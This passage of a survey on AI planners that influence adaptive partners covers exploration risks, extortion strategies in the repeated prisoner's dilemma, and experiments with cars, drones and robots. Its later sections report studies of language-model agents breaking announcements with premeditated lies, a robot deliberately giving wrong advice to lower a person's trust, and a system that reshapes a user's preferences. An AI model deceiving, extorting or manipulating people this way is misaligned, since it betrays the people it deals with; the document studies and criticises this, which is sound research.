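Over the first two rounds, the team earns 43 points on the indirect path and 40 with the jump. From the third round on, it earns the same either way, so the indirect path is the highest-scoring way to reach the best outcome. Compared with staying at a₀, the indirect path leaves the team 15 points behind after one round, 7 behind after two and 8 ahead after three.

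The best path depends on how much the partner remembers. Suppose it responds to the mix of the planner's last three actions. If the planner jumps to a₂, the partner now plays b₀ for two rounds before it switches, so the first five rounds earn 0, 0, 40, 40 and 40, a total of 120. The indirect path earns 10, 10, 33, 33 and 33, a total of 119, so the jump is now slightly better. (Stone and colleagues print a larger difference because of a slip in addition, but they rank the paths correctly.)

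Indirect paths are common in larger games. Among 1,000 random games with three actions each and a partner that remembers one round, 44 had a starting point from which an indirect path was best. With ten actions each, 928 did. Finding the best path is quick if the partner remembers only one round, but the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the partner's memory.

In this game the planner can do fairly well even if it doesn't know whether the partner remembers one round or three. On either path, the partner's first response reveals its memory. By the figures above, the indirect path gains 3 points if the partner remembers one round and loses 1 if it remembers three, so the indirect path is better if the planner thinks the shorter memory is more than 25% likely. A wrong guess loses at most 3 points, because the planner can still lead the partner to the best outcome afterwards.

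### When a test cannot be undone

Defecting to learn how a partner reacts can permanently end the partner's cooperation. Suppose a planner and a partner have cooperated from the start of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs (R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1) and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The partner may always cooperate, play tit-for-tat, or defect forever once the planner defects. All three types would have behaved identically so far, and the planner can tell them apart only by defecting.

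Continued cooperation yields a total of 30. If the planner tests a tit-for-tat partner by defecting once and then goes back to cooperating, its total falls by 0.7 to 29.3. Against a partner that never forgives, the same test leaves the planner with at most 14, as before, whatever it does later, so it loses at least 16.

This makes the usual ways of exploring dangerous. A simple learning program may occasionally try a random action to check whether something better is available. If it defects at random in 5% of rounds, it has a 92% chance of defecting at least once within 50 rounds, which would permanently end an unforgiving partner's cooperation.

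In *Exploration Strategies for Model-based Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (1999), David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch describe a planner that keeps several models of the partner's strategy, each with a probability, and looks ahead under all of them. The planner values an action for its payoff and for what the partner's response would reveal, but also counts the damage the action would do if one of the less favorable models were true. In experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this approach did better than other exploration methods.

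Suppose the planner considers only the partner that always cooperates and the one that never forgives. If the partner always cooperates, a planner that cares only about its own payoff can keep defecting, for a total of 50. Testing therefore gains 20 if the partner always cooperates and loses 16 if it never forgives, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that the partner always cooperates is above 44%. At 30%, the planner should not test, even though the test would reveal for certain which partner it faces.

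The planner is protected only against the partners in its list of models. If the list left out the unforgiving partner, the planner would expect to lose at most 0.7 and would go ahead.

### Regret that counts the partner's reaction

Learning theorists often judge a method by its regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by always taking the best single action. The usual definition assumes that the other side would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. That assumption is reasonable for the weather but wrong for a partner that reacts to the learner.

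Suppose the planner plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a tit-for-tat partner. Policy regret compares the planner's payoff with what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with the partner reacting to that action from the start.

| Planner's conduct | Payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |

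A planner that always defects has no ordinary regret, because defecting was the best reply to each move the partner actually made. A planner that always cooperates appears to have missed 200 points, because ordinary regret is calculated as if the partner would have kept cooperating with a defector. Policy regret is lower for the planner that always cooperates than for the one that always defects.

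Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) that no method can keep policy regret low against every partner with unlimited memory. With the unforgiving partner, for example, a single early mistake can lower every later payoff. If the partner's memory is limited, the planner can repeat each action for a block of rounds and compare the blocks. Against tit-for-tat, ten rounds of cooperation after a defection earn 27 points, while ten rounds of defection after cooperation earn 14. In a one-round trial, defection would have looked better, earning 5 points to cooperation's 0.

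### Risking only what cooperation has earned

A planner can also limit how much it risks when testing a partner. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that a planner cannot promote cooperation without becoming somewhat open to exploitation. But the risk can be small, because the planner can use its gains from earlier cooperation to cover larger risks later.

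As an invented example, suppose each player can give up to 1 unit a round, and the other receives three times what is given. The planner is willing to end up at most 0.05 units worse off than if it had never given anything.

| Round | Planner gives | Reserve if the partner gives the same | Reserve if the partner gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0 |
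| 4 | 1.00 | 3.35 | 0.35 |

The reserve triples with each round of full reciprocation, so the planner can give the maximum from the fourth round on. If the partner stops reciprocating at any point, the planner loses at most the original 0.05.

The limit caps the planner's losses, but the planner can still miss out on gains from cooperation. A partner that takes anything less than full generosity as an insult, and never forgives it, would withdraw after the first gift of 0.05. The planner would then lose the relationship, even though its losses stayed within the limit.

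### Learning how a partner changes

The planners described so far choose among a few simple rules the partner might follow. In robotics, researchers have tried to learn the partner's rule from experience. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* introduced LILI, a method that assumes the partner keeps one strategy during an interaction and may change it before the next.

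LILI trains three parts together. An encoder, which is a neural network, reads the record of the last interaction and outputs a short list of numbers, z, to represent the partner's *next* strategy. The robot never sees the true strategy, so a second network, the decoder, has to use z to predict what happens in the next interaction and what reward the robot gets. This forces z to capture whatever matters about the partner. The third part is a policy that chooses the robot's actions given z. Training maximises

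Σᵢ γⁱ E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, zⁱ) ]

where i counts interactions, t counts steps within one, and s is the physical state. Because the robot's conduct in one interaction affects z in the next, it can pay to accept a lower reward now. A short-sighted version of LILI predicts z in the same way but maximises only the reward from the current interaction.

The difference showed in a simulated chase around a circle, where the robot tried to get close to a hidden target. The target moved clockwise if the robot had finished the last interaction inside the circle and anticlockwise if it had finished outside. The short-sighted robot reached the target accurately each time. The far-sighted robot deliberately stopped short or overshot, which kept the target close to the robot's starting point, and it collected more reward overall.

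In air hockey, the opponent was another robot that aimed away from wherever the learner had last blocked. LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, compared with 44% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner earned a bonus for blocking on the left. The opponent never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so it could aim left at most half the time. It aimed left 41% of the time when the learner planned to influence it, but spread its shots evenly over the three directions against the short-sighted version. The average reward was 1.15 with influence and 1.00 without it.

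The only human opponent faced the short-sighted version, which blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The far-sighted robot had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed against a person's less exact shots. The human result therefore supports the robot's predictions but doesn't test whether it can influence a person.

Later methods dealt with partners that are harder to predict. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) rewards the robot for getting its partner to keep the same strategy, which makes the partner easier to work with. However, a stable partner may still be uncooperative, for example by always defecting. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) trains a robot with a range of partners and, when it meets a new one, tries behaviours that worked with the earlier ones. In a user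 study, people and the robot built towers together.

### When the way a partner reacts may change

People can also get used to being influenced. Sagheb and colleagues had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator meet an autonomous car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car was designed to slow them down, and each time it planned on the assumption that the driver would respond to its plan in whatever way maximized the driver's own reward. This strategy worked at first, but by the end the online participants passed the car more often and the simulator drivers got further along the road. The simulator drivers had practised to an expert level beforehand, so better driving skills are unlikely to explain the change.

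Sagheb and colleagues therefore describe the human with two hidden quantities. One is the current strategy, z, such as driving defensively. The other, φ, is the rule by which the strategy changes in response to the robot:

human's action = π(s, z)

z′ = g_S(s, robot's action, human's action, z, φ)

φ′ = g_L(s, robot's action, human's action, φ)

In the investment game, z would be the partner's stance and φ the table of probabilities for how investment changes that stance. Shah and Pashea's planner knows the table, which never changes. Here the planner is unsure what the table contains and expects its own actions to change it, as when repeated merging makes drivers more aggressive.

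The planner keeps a belief about both z and φ, updates it after each human action, and chooses actions to maximize expected total reward. This is a POMDP in which the planner can see part of the state, and the researchers solved it approximately by sampling possible futures. LILI is a simplified case that uses a single best estimate of the partner instead of a full belief and treats φ as fixed.

In the first simulation, the driver initially responded to the car, but began to take the lead if the car had merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters. After a crash, the driver went back to responding. Over 100 encounters, the planner that allowed for this change slowed the driver more, had fewer collisions and earned more reward than one that did not. However, it was given the two possibilities, that the driver would lead or respond, so it only had to infer which applied.

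The second set of tests compared the planner with a later method related to LILI in a chase, a driving task and a task where a robot arm had to reach for the same object as a person. Each method interacted with 50 simulated people 100 times. The planner that tracked changes in φ influenced them more often in all three tasks.

In a drone study, eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower while a drone crossed their path. Each met two versions of the drone 25 times. The first was designed on the assumption that people respond in a fixed way. The second used a simplified form of the new method, which looked one step ahead and whose reward included a bonus for keeping people unsure about the drone's goals. In practice, it switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. The second version spent significantly less time backing up.

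This is limited evidence for planning under uncertainty. The drone's own rule for giving way directly affects how long it backs up, and a drone that varied its distance at random might have done as well. The statistical test also counted individual crossings rather than the eleven participants, so it overstates how certain the result is.

Twenty people drove alongside an autonomous car that tried to slow them on a highway and to cross first at an intersection. Each person encountered each of three versions of the car 30 times in each setting, for 180 encounters per person. The first version assumed fixed human responses, the second added random noise to the first one's actions, and the third used the full method. The researchers measured how far the person got, the car's reward and the number of collisions.

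On both roads, the car earned more reward and people made less progress with the full method than with either alternative. The car using the full method also had fewer collisions at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway. People found it the hardest of the three cars to predict and said they changed their driving more in response to it.

This is a better test than the drone study because it included the noisy car, whose small random movements alone did not produce the same effect. But the full method was also less predictable than the noisy car, so unpredictability may still explain part of its success. Only the simulations compared the method with a car that learned each driver's strategy but treated φ as fixed, so the benefit of planning for changes in φ is less certain with real drivers.

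### Paying learners to change

A planner can also influence others by paying them. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies a mediator that stands outside a game and adds payments to the players' rewards. The players update their policies based on their current policies and the rewards on offer, but the mediator doesn't know their exact learning rule. It has a list of possible rules and can simulate each one, but it gets only one attempt with the real players.

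The mediator chooses a payment strategy ψ to maximise

(1/|F|) Σ_f E[ β × G(final policies) − total payments ]

where the sum runs over the learning rules f in F, |F| is their number, and G measures how good the final outcome is. The weight β sets how much the mediator will pay for a better outcome. Payments can depend on everything the players have done so far, so ψ includes a plan for learning about them.

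Any strategy with lower payments or a smaller distance from the goal than the solution under one learning rule must have higher payments or a larger distance under some rule. If β is large enough, the solution's final outcome is also close to the goal whichever rule is true. Suppose that some strategy gets within ε/|F| of the goal under every rule, and that total payments can never exceed M. The solution's average distance across the rules is at most ε/|F| + M/β. Its distance under any single rule is at most |F| times that average, and so at most ε + |F|M/β. The mediator can make the second term as small as it likes by raising β.

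Huang and colleagues tested this in a version of the stag hunt that pays each player 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. The players often settle on gathering when left alone. The mediator knew that the players learned either slowly or quickly, but not which. The table shows how often each payment strategy brought them within 0.01 of the goal, and the average total payment.

| Payment strategy | Slow learners | Fast learners |
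|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99%, paying 10.6 | 100%, paying 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13%, paying 7.6 | 100%, paying 5.6 |
| Learns which they are | 87%, paying 10.5 | 99%, paying 6.1 |

A mediator that learned which players it faced saved about a quarter of the payment to fast learners, but it was less reliable with slow learners than a mediator that assumed slow learning. If missing the goal would be very bad, assuming slow learning may be the better choice.

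When many rules are possible, the mediator first explores and then acts on its best estimate. In one test, each of ten players could be one of three types, which gives 59,049 combinations. Some players learned more slowly once payments passed a threshold, so the mediator could not distinguish them from the rest using small payments. It identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps when it chose payments to reveal them, but needed more than 300 steps with random payments.

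Huang and colleagues guarantee success after exploration only if the goal remains reachable from wherever exploration leaves the players. A partner that never forgives would violate this condition.

In *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, Widmer, Huang and He (2025) extend steering to very large populations, where the mediator doesn't know the game either. They assume that over any stretch of rounds, each agent does nearly as well on average as the best fixed policy would have done against the rewards offered. This is close to the ordinary no-regret condition, so the agents need not consider how their behaviour affects later payments. Agents that did consider this might hold out for larger payments.

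Under one of Widmer and colleagues' rules, the mediator pays less as more people choose the intended action. Suppose everyone should choose A, but only 60% do. The mediator would pay 0.8 for A and nothing for B. The payment for A would fall to 0.2 at 90% and to zero at 100%.

If the agents have no rewards of their own, both the average distance from the goal and the average payment approach zero over time, even when the mediator has to learn how the game works. With a typical kind of learner, the upper bound on total distance grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. The bound on the average therefore falls roughly as T^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

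If the agents do have their own rewards, the payments may never end. Widmer and colleagues guarantee only that the payments will not greatly exceed a baseline that cancels out the differences in those rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates gains 2 points by defecting, so a mediator would have to keep offering about 2 points a round to sustain cooperation. In the stag hunt, it could stop paying once both players hunted stag, because neither would then gain by switching.

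### Inferring a strategy and responding to it

Language models may be able to infer a partner's strategy from past play without further training. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) analyses agents that sample one possible strategy for the partner in proportion to its probability, then choose the best long-run response to it.

An agent that acts on one guess about its partner's strategy loses some payoff compared with planning for all the possibilities. Kang proves that, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this loss is at most the probability that two strategies drawn at random from the agent's beliefs would differ. If the agent assigns probability 0.9 to one strategy and 0.1 to another, the bound is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.02, so the bound shrinks as the agent becomes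 more certain.

The main theorem states that if all the agents learn to predict the course of play and eventually respond almost optimally to their predictions, play will come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. For agents that draw one strategy at random, the proof requires that:

- each agent starts with a finite list of strategies that includes the partner's true one;
- the record of play eventually rules out every strategy that would call for a different response;
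- the agents carry out the plans they select;
- the game is not one of a class that includes rock-paper-scissors.

The first condition is hard to meet because the partner also learns and plans. The theorem also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so agents can settle on it without contradicting the theorem.

Kang tested three procedures with Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, in five games that included the prisoner's dilemma and a market where a seller can cheat a buyer. Two copies of the model played at least 200 rounds, and the game then continued with probability 0.75 each round. In the first procedure, the model chose an action directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the partner's next move and then chose. In the third, it picked the partner's likely strategy from a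 list, and the procedure simulated possible responses to find the best one. The table gives the range across the five games for rounds 190 to 200.

| Share of rounds that matched | Direct choice | Predict the next move | Infer the strategy and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, known payoffs | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative target, known payoffs | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Cooperative target, unknown payoffs | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

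In the first row, direct choice failed only in the market game. Mutual defection counted as a success in the prisoner's dilemma, so this row provides little evidence about cooperation. In the other two, the prompt described a particular cooperative strategy that the partner might well follow. All three procedures received this information, but only the one that planned over later rounds used it consistently. In the last row, each agent saw only its own payoffs, with random noise, and had to learn the rewards as it played.

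The results show that looking ahead can help a model keep to a cooperative strategy that it already expects its partner to follow, but not that the agents could have discovered that strategy themselves or persuaded a doubtful partner to adopt it. The theorem has a similar limit, because it requires accurate predictions only about the play that occurs. Two agents that have always defected may predict each other perfectly and never find out that one of them would have reciprocated a cooperative move.

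## Cooperation or exploitation: whose interests influence serves

In many of the examples so far, a planner that cared only about its own payoff got its partner to cooperate. It is tempting to conclude that planned influence is good for both sides. The argument would go like this:

1. The planner maximises its own long-term reward.
2. That reward is higher when the partner cooperates.
3. The planner will therefore use its influence to make the partner cooperate.
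4. Both will therefore be better off.

The first step is true of most of the planners discussed so far. The second holds in the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, where the partner's cooperation adds 3 points to the planner's score if the planner cooperates and 4 if it defects. The third follows if the planner gives up little enough to influence the partner.

A selfish planner that wants its partner to cooperate need not always cooperate in return. If the partner cooperates, the planner gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it does best when the partner keeps cooperating while it defects. It will therefore cooperate only as much as it must to keep the partner cooperating. The trustees that coaxed investors and later kept the money did this, as did the sellers that alternated between earning trust and betraying it, and the language model that Garcia Segura and colleagues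 trained to shape another.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, show that a planner can fix how the two players share the gains from cooperation, whatever the partner does. Let s₁ be the planner's average payoff per round and s₂ the partner's. Joint defection gives each player 1 point, and an extortionate strategy enforces

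s₁ − 1 = χ(s₂ − 1)

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With χ = 3, the planner gains three times as much over joint defection as its partner does. One strategy that achieves this needs only the result of the previous round:

| Previous round | Probability that the planner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the planner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
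| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose the partner always cooperates, and let c be the share of rounds in which the planner cooperates. In the long run, c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), so c = 7/11. The planner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73 points and the partner 3 × 7/11 = 1.91. The same method gives the payoffs for a partner that cooperates less:

| Partner cooperates | Planner's payoff | Partner's payoff |
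|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| In half of all rounds, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The partner scores higher the more it cooperates, so a partner that learns to raise its own score will tend towards full cooperation. In numerical tests with χ = 5, Press and Dyson found that such a partner always reached full cooperation, although they did not prove that it must. Remembering more of the game would not help the partner.

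Whether this counts as mutual benefit depends on the comparison, because the partner gets almost twice what it would from joint defection but over a third less than the 3 points it would get if both cooperated. Greed is also limited, because the partner's best payoff falls towards 1 as χ rises, leaving it less reason to cooperate. At χ = 1 the shares are equal, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce this.

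### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without telling them what they were playing against. All four programs rewarded cooperation and were designed so that people would earn the most by always cooperating. Two were extortionate, meaning they were also designed to earn more than the other player. The other two were generous and were not designed to do so.

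The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 67.7% with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion refused to cooperate at all. Against the more extortionate program, cooperating 10% less reduced a person's earnings by 1.1 cents a round and the program's by 2.9 cents.

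Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment, and more than half of the participants said a concern for equality had affected their decisions. But participants were almost four times as likely to cooperate after the program had cooperated as after it had defected. Extortionate programs defect more often, so this habit would have reduced cooperation with them even if nobody meant to punish.

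The resistance also depended on whether people knew they were playing a computer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students. Some were told that their opponent was a computer, and games lasted either 60 or 500 rounds. Among students who were not told, generosity earned more at both lengths. Among those who were, the two strategies earned about the same over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds extortion averaged 2.94 points and generosity 2.26. People by then cooperated about equally with both, in 68% and 65% of rounds.

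Even there, extortion earned slightly less than the 3 points of joint cooperation over the whole game, but it averaged 3.13 in the last 60 rounds. People may care less about fairness when they deal with a machine, and 500 rounds gave them time to learn that cooperating earned them more.

### What makes fair cooperation worthwhile

A selfish planner has a reason to share more equally if its partner punishes unfairness, as many people in the shorter games did. Punishment doesn't work if the planner has other reasons to earn more than its partner. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortion is harder to discourage when players earn a bonus for it.

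A partner that also plans can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. Suppose it defects for ten rounds against the planner with χ = 3, and the planner then switches to full cooperation. The partner loses about 9.1 points by refusing and gains 1.09 points a round afterwards, so it more than recovers its loss after nine more rounds. The planner loses 2.73 points in each round of refusal, but gives up only 0.73 a round by cooperating fully. Press and Dyson compare this refusal to rejecting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game. Refusing achieves nothing if the planner will no longer revise its strategy. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that unbending strategies can foster fairness and cooperation, which suggests that a partner should not always adapt to the other player's strategy.

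Whether one person can extort another depends on the game. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

If a partner can leave, the planner must offer at least what the partner could earn elsewhere. By Press and Dyson's formula, a partner that could earn 2.5 points a round elsewhere would accept an extortion factor of at most 1.56, which would leave the planner with 3.33 points. But this protects the partner only if the partner is the one who can leave. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the stronger player in a group could have a partner replaced. Stronger players who extorted earned 27.1 cents a round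 and their partners earned 16.1, while stronger players who did not extort and their partners each earned 22.1.

Finally, the planner may value its partner's payoff for its own sake. Suppose it gives that payoff a weight of w and its own a weight of 1 − w. When it exploits a partner that always cooperates, the partner loses 1.5 points for each point the planner gains, so the planner prefers full cooperation if w is above 0.4. The same threshold applies whether the planner extorts or always defects. Unlike the other three conditions, valuing the partner's payoff protects a partner that cannot punish, plan or leave.

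### Language models that break their word

Some language models seem to take advantage of partners that do not defend themselves. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did very badly among hostile opponents.

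In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) let the models talk before acting. Five agents played a game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced in turn what it would do, heard the other announcements and then acted. The announcements were not binding. After acting, each agent saw what everyone had done and rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. These ratings became part of its instructions for the next round.

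The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model. The figures in brackets, calculated from the reported rates, are the share of those cases that were premeditated, meaning that the private plan already differed from the announcement.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma: order a cheap or expensive dish and split the bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
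| El Farol: go to a bar that is fun only if under half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Commons: take fish from a lake that can collapse | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma: give up a reward so that nobody suffers a loss | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods: pay into a shared pool | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link: choose an effort level, with rewards set by the lowest | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

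No model was consistently honest or dishonest. An agent that breaks its announcement isn't necessarily exploiting the others. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents typically announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, so they averaged 2.99 points each, while GPT agents all ordered the expensive dish and got 2.00 each.

The premeditation rates are based on what the models wrote, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may not reflect how the models reached their decisions. Each agent was also told to maximise its outcome, and was asked separately what it would do and what it would say. This may have encouraged some of the models to plan to say one thing and do another.

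Trust mostly followed honesty. In the diner's dilemma, trust among GPT agents stayed close to 1. Trust among Claude agents rose from 1.00 to 2.92 after they went from breaking all their announcements in the first round to breaking between 6% and 28% in later rounds. But greater trust did not always mean greater cooperation. When one Claude agent played with four GPT agents, both models first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive dish. Trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but every agent still earned 2 points. In the public goods game, Claude agents came to trust each other more and also contributed more.

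In the diner's dilemma, a lone Llama agent scored lower than its partners, averaging 0.82 points to the GPT agents' 2.37 and 0.02 to the Claude agents' 2.62. It tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. It did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing every other announcement. These gaps persisted for all ten rounds. However, two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned 2.85 points more than the GPT agents did, so the result depends heavily on the mix of agents.

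### Lowering a person's trust on purpose

A planner can gain by destroying its partner's trust. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that scouts buildings for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The person follows the advice with probability equal to their trust in the robot. Otherwise, in one version of the model, they do the opposite.

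In that version, a person with trust of 0.2 does the opposite of what the robot says 80% of the time. By deliberately giving this person wrong advice, the robot gets the action it wants as often as an honest robot does from a person with trust of 0.8. Trust near 0.5 is the least useful to the robot, and lowering it is faster than raising it because a failure counts twice as much as a success. From an even record of 50 to 50, one success raises trust to 0.55, while one failure lowers it to 0.42. The robot therefore gave wrong advice at neutral trust to make the person distrust it. When trust started at 0.33, it ended at about 0.23, and the team did slightly better than when trust started at 0.67.

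The robot had the same reward as the team, based on the person's health and the time taken. It misled the person to protect them, so a shared objective does not guarantee honest influence.

The result depends on how people behave when they distrust a robot. In a second version of the simulation, distrustful people ignored the robot's advice and used their own judgement, so the robot had no reason to lower their trust. When trust started low, a robot that wrongly expected these people to do the opposite of what it advised scored 10% to 14% worse than one that expected them to use their own judgement. No people took part, so the simulations show only that a reward-maximising robot might lower people's trust if it expected distrustful people to do the opposite of what it advised.

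### Which preferences count

A planner that gives weight to its partner's welfare needs to know what is good for the partner. This becomes unclear if the planner can change what the partner wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting a person's reward function depend on a state of mind that an AI system can affect.

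In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them and rates the first at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who approves and rates each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them breaks even after two steps and gains from the third on, so it will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

Counting only a person's initial preferences does not solve the problem. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him one. If Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, a system that serves his initial ambition will make him a poet and keep him unhappy.

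Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe influence most people would welcome. The mathematics alone cannot determine which of a person's possible selves should decide.

### Manipulation, or just interaction?

One objection is that choosing actions for their effect on a person's trust or preferences is manipulation, even if the person benefits. Sagheb and colleagues say that robots inevitably influence the people around them. Even a car that always gives way may make other drivers more aggressive. Designers therefore cause such effects even when they ignore them.

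This reply shows that some influence is unavoidable, but it does not justify every means or aim. A useful test is whether the influence would still work if the partner knew about it. A generous return to an investor can pass because the investor does get more money. Deliberately bad advice and false announcements fail. But extortion can also pass, because it relies on the partner learning that it earns more by cooperating, and a partner that understands the strategy may give in sooner. The test can therefore identify deception, but it cannot establish whether the terms are fair.

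### What the remedies cost and miss

Telling people a planner's aim would undermine influence that works only in secret. It might also weaken some harmless influence, for instance if people discount a kind gesture once they know its purpose. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people who knew they were playing a computer were easier to extort in long games, which suggests that partial openness can backfire. The experiment does not test full openness, because these people did not know the computer's aim.

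A designer can require that a person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. This rules out converting Bob, but also teaching or therapy that changes people for the better. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that satisfies the rule is to do nothing. To apply the rule, the designer must also know how the person would have changed anyway.

Shortening a system's planning horizon is a cruder way to limit its influence. A system that looked only two steps ahead would gain nothing by converting Bob. But misleading headlines attract clicks at once and lose trust later, so a short-sighted system will use them where a far-sighted one would not. A short horizon would also prevent the system from building or repairing trust.

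**Penalties for induced change.** A designer can penalize the planner for inducing a change instead of forbidding it. Over n steps, the planner gains 100(n − 2) by converting Bob, so a single penalty of 500 no longer deters it once it plans more than seven steps ahead. A penalty of 100 for every step that Bob spends converted would work at any horizon. Either penalty would also discourage changes that Bob might later be glad of.

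Guo and colleagues gave a robot a bonus for gaining trust and reduced the bonus as the mission went on. The bonus hardly worsened the team's score when trust started high. When trust started low, it made the score 6% to 8% worse if people did the opposite of what the robot advised. The robot also still gave wrong advice at the last site to people who distrusted it. A larger bonus might have prevented this, but a robot that only maximises trust can harm the team's work.

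A planner that gives enough weight to its partner's payoff has no motive for extortion, though its own payoff is somewhat lower. It could still mislead people for their own good, as the scouting robot did, or make them easier to satisfy.

To deal with changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues propose that a policy should be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might come to have. There should also be no other policy that is better by some of those preferences and worse by none. In Bob's case, only inaction meets both conditions. They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled how to deal with changing preferences.

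Comparing a policy only with inaction would still allow extortion. If inaction means joint defection, a partner whose preferences never change gets 1.91 points under extortion instead of 1. The full proposal excludes extortion because it allows only the policy that is best for such a partner. The planner would therefore have to set aside any interests of its own.
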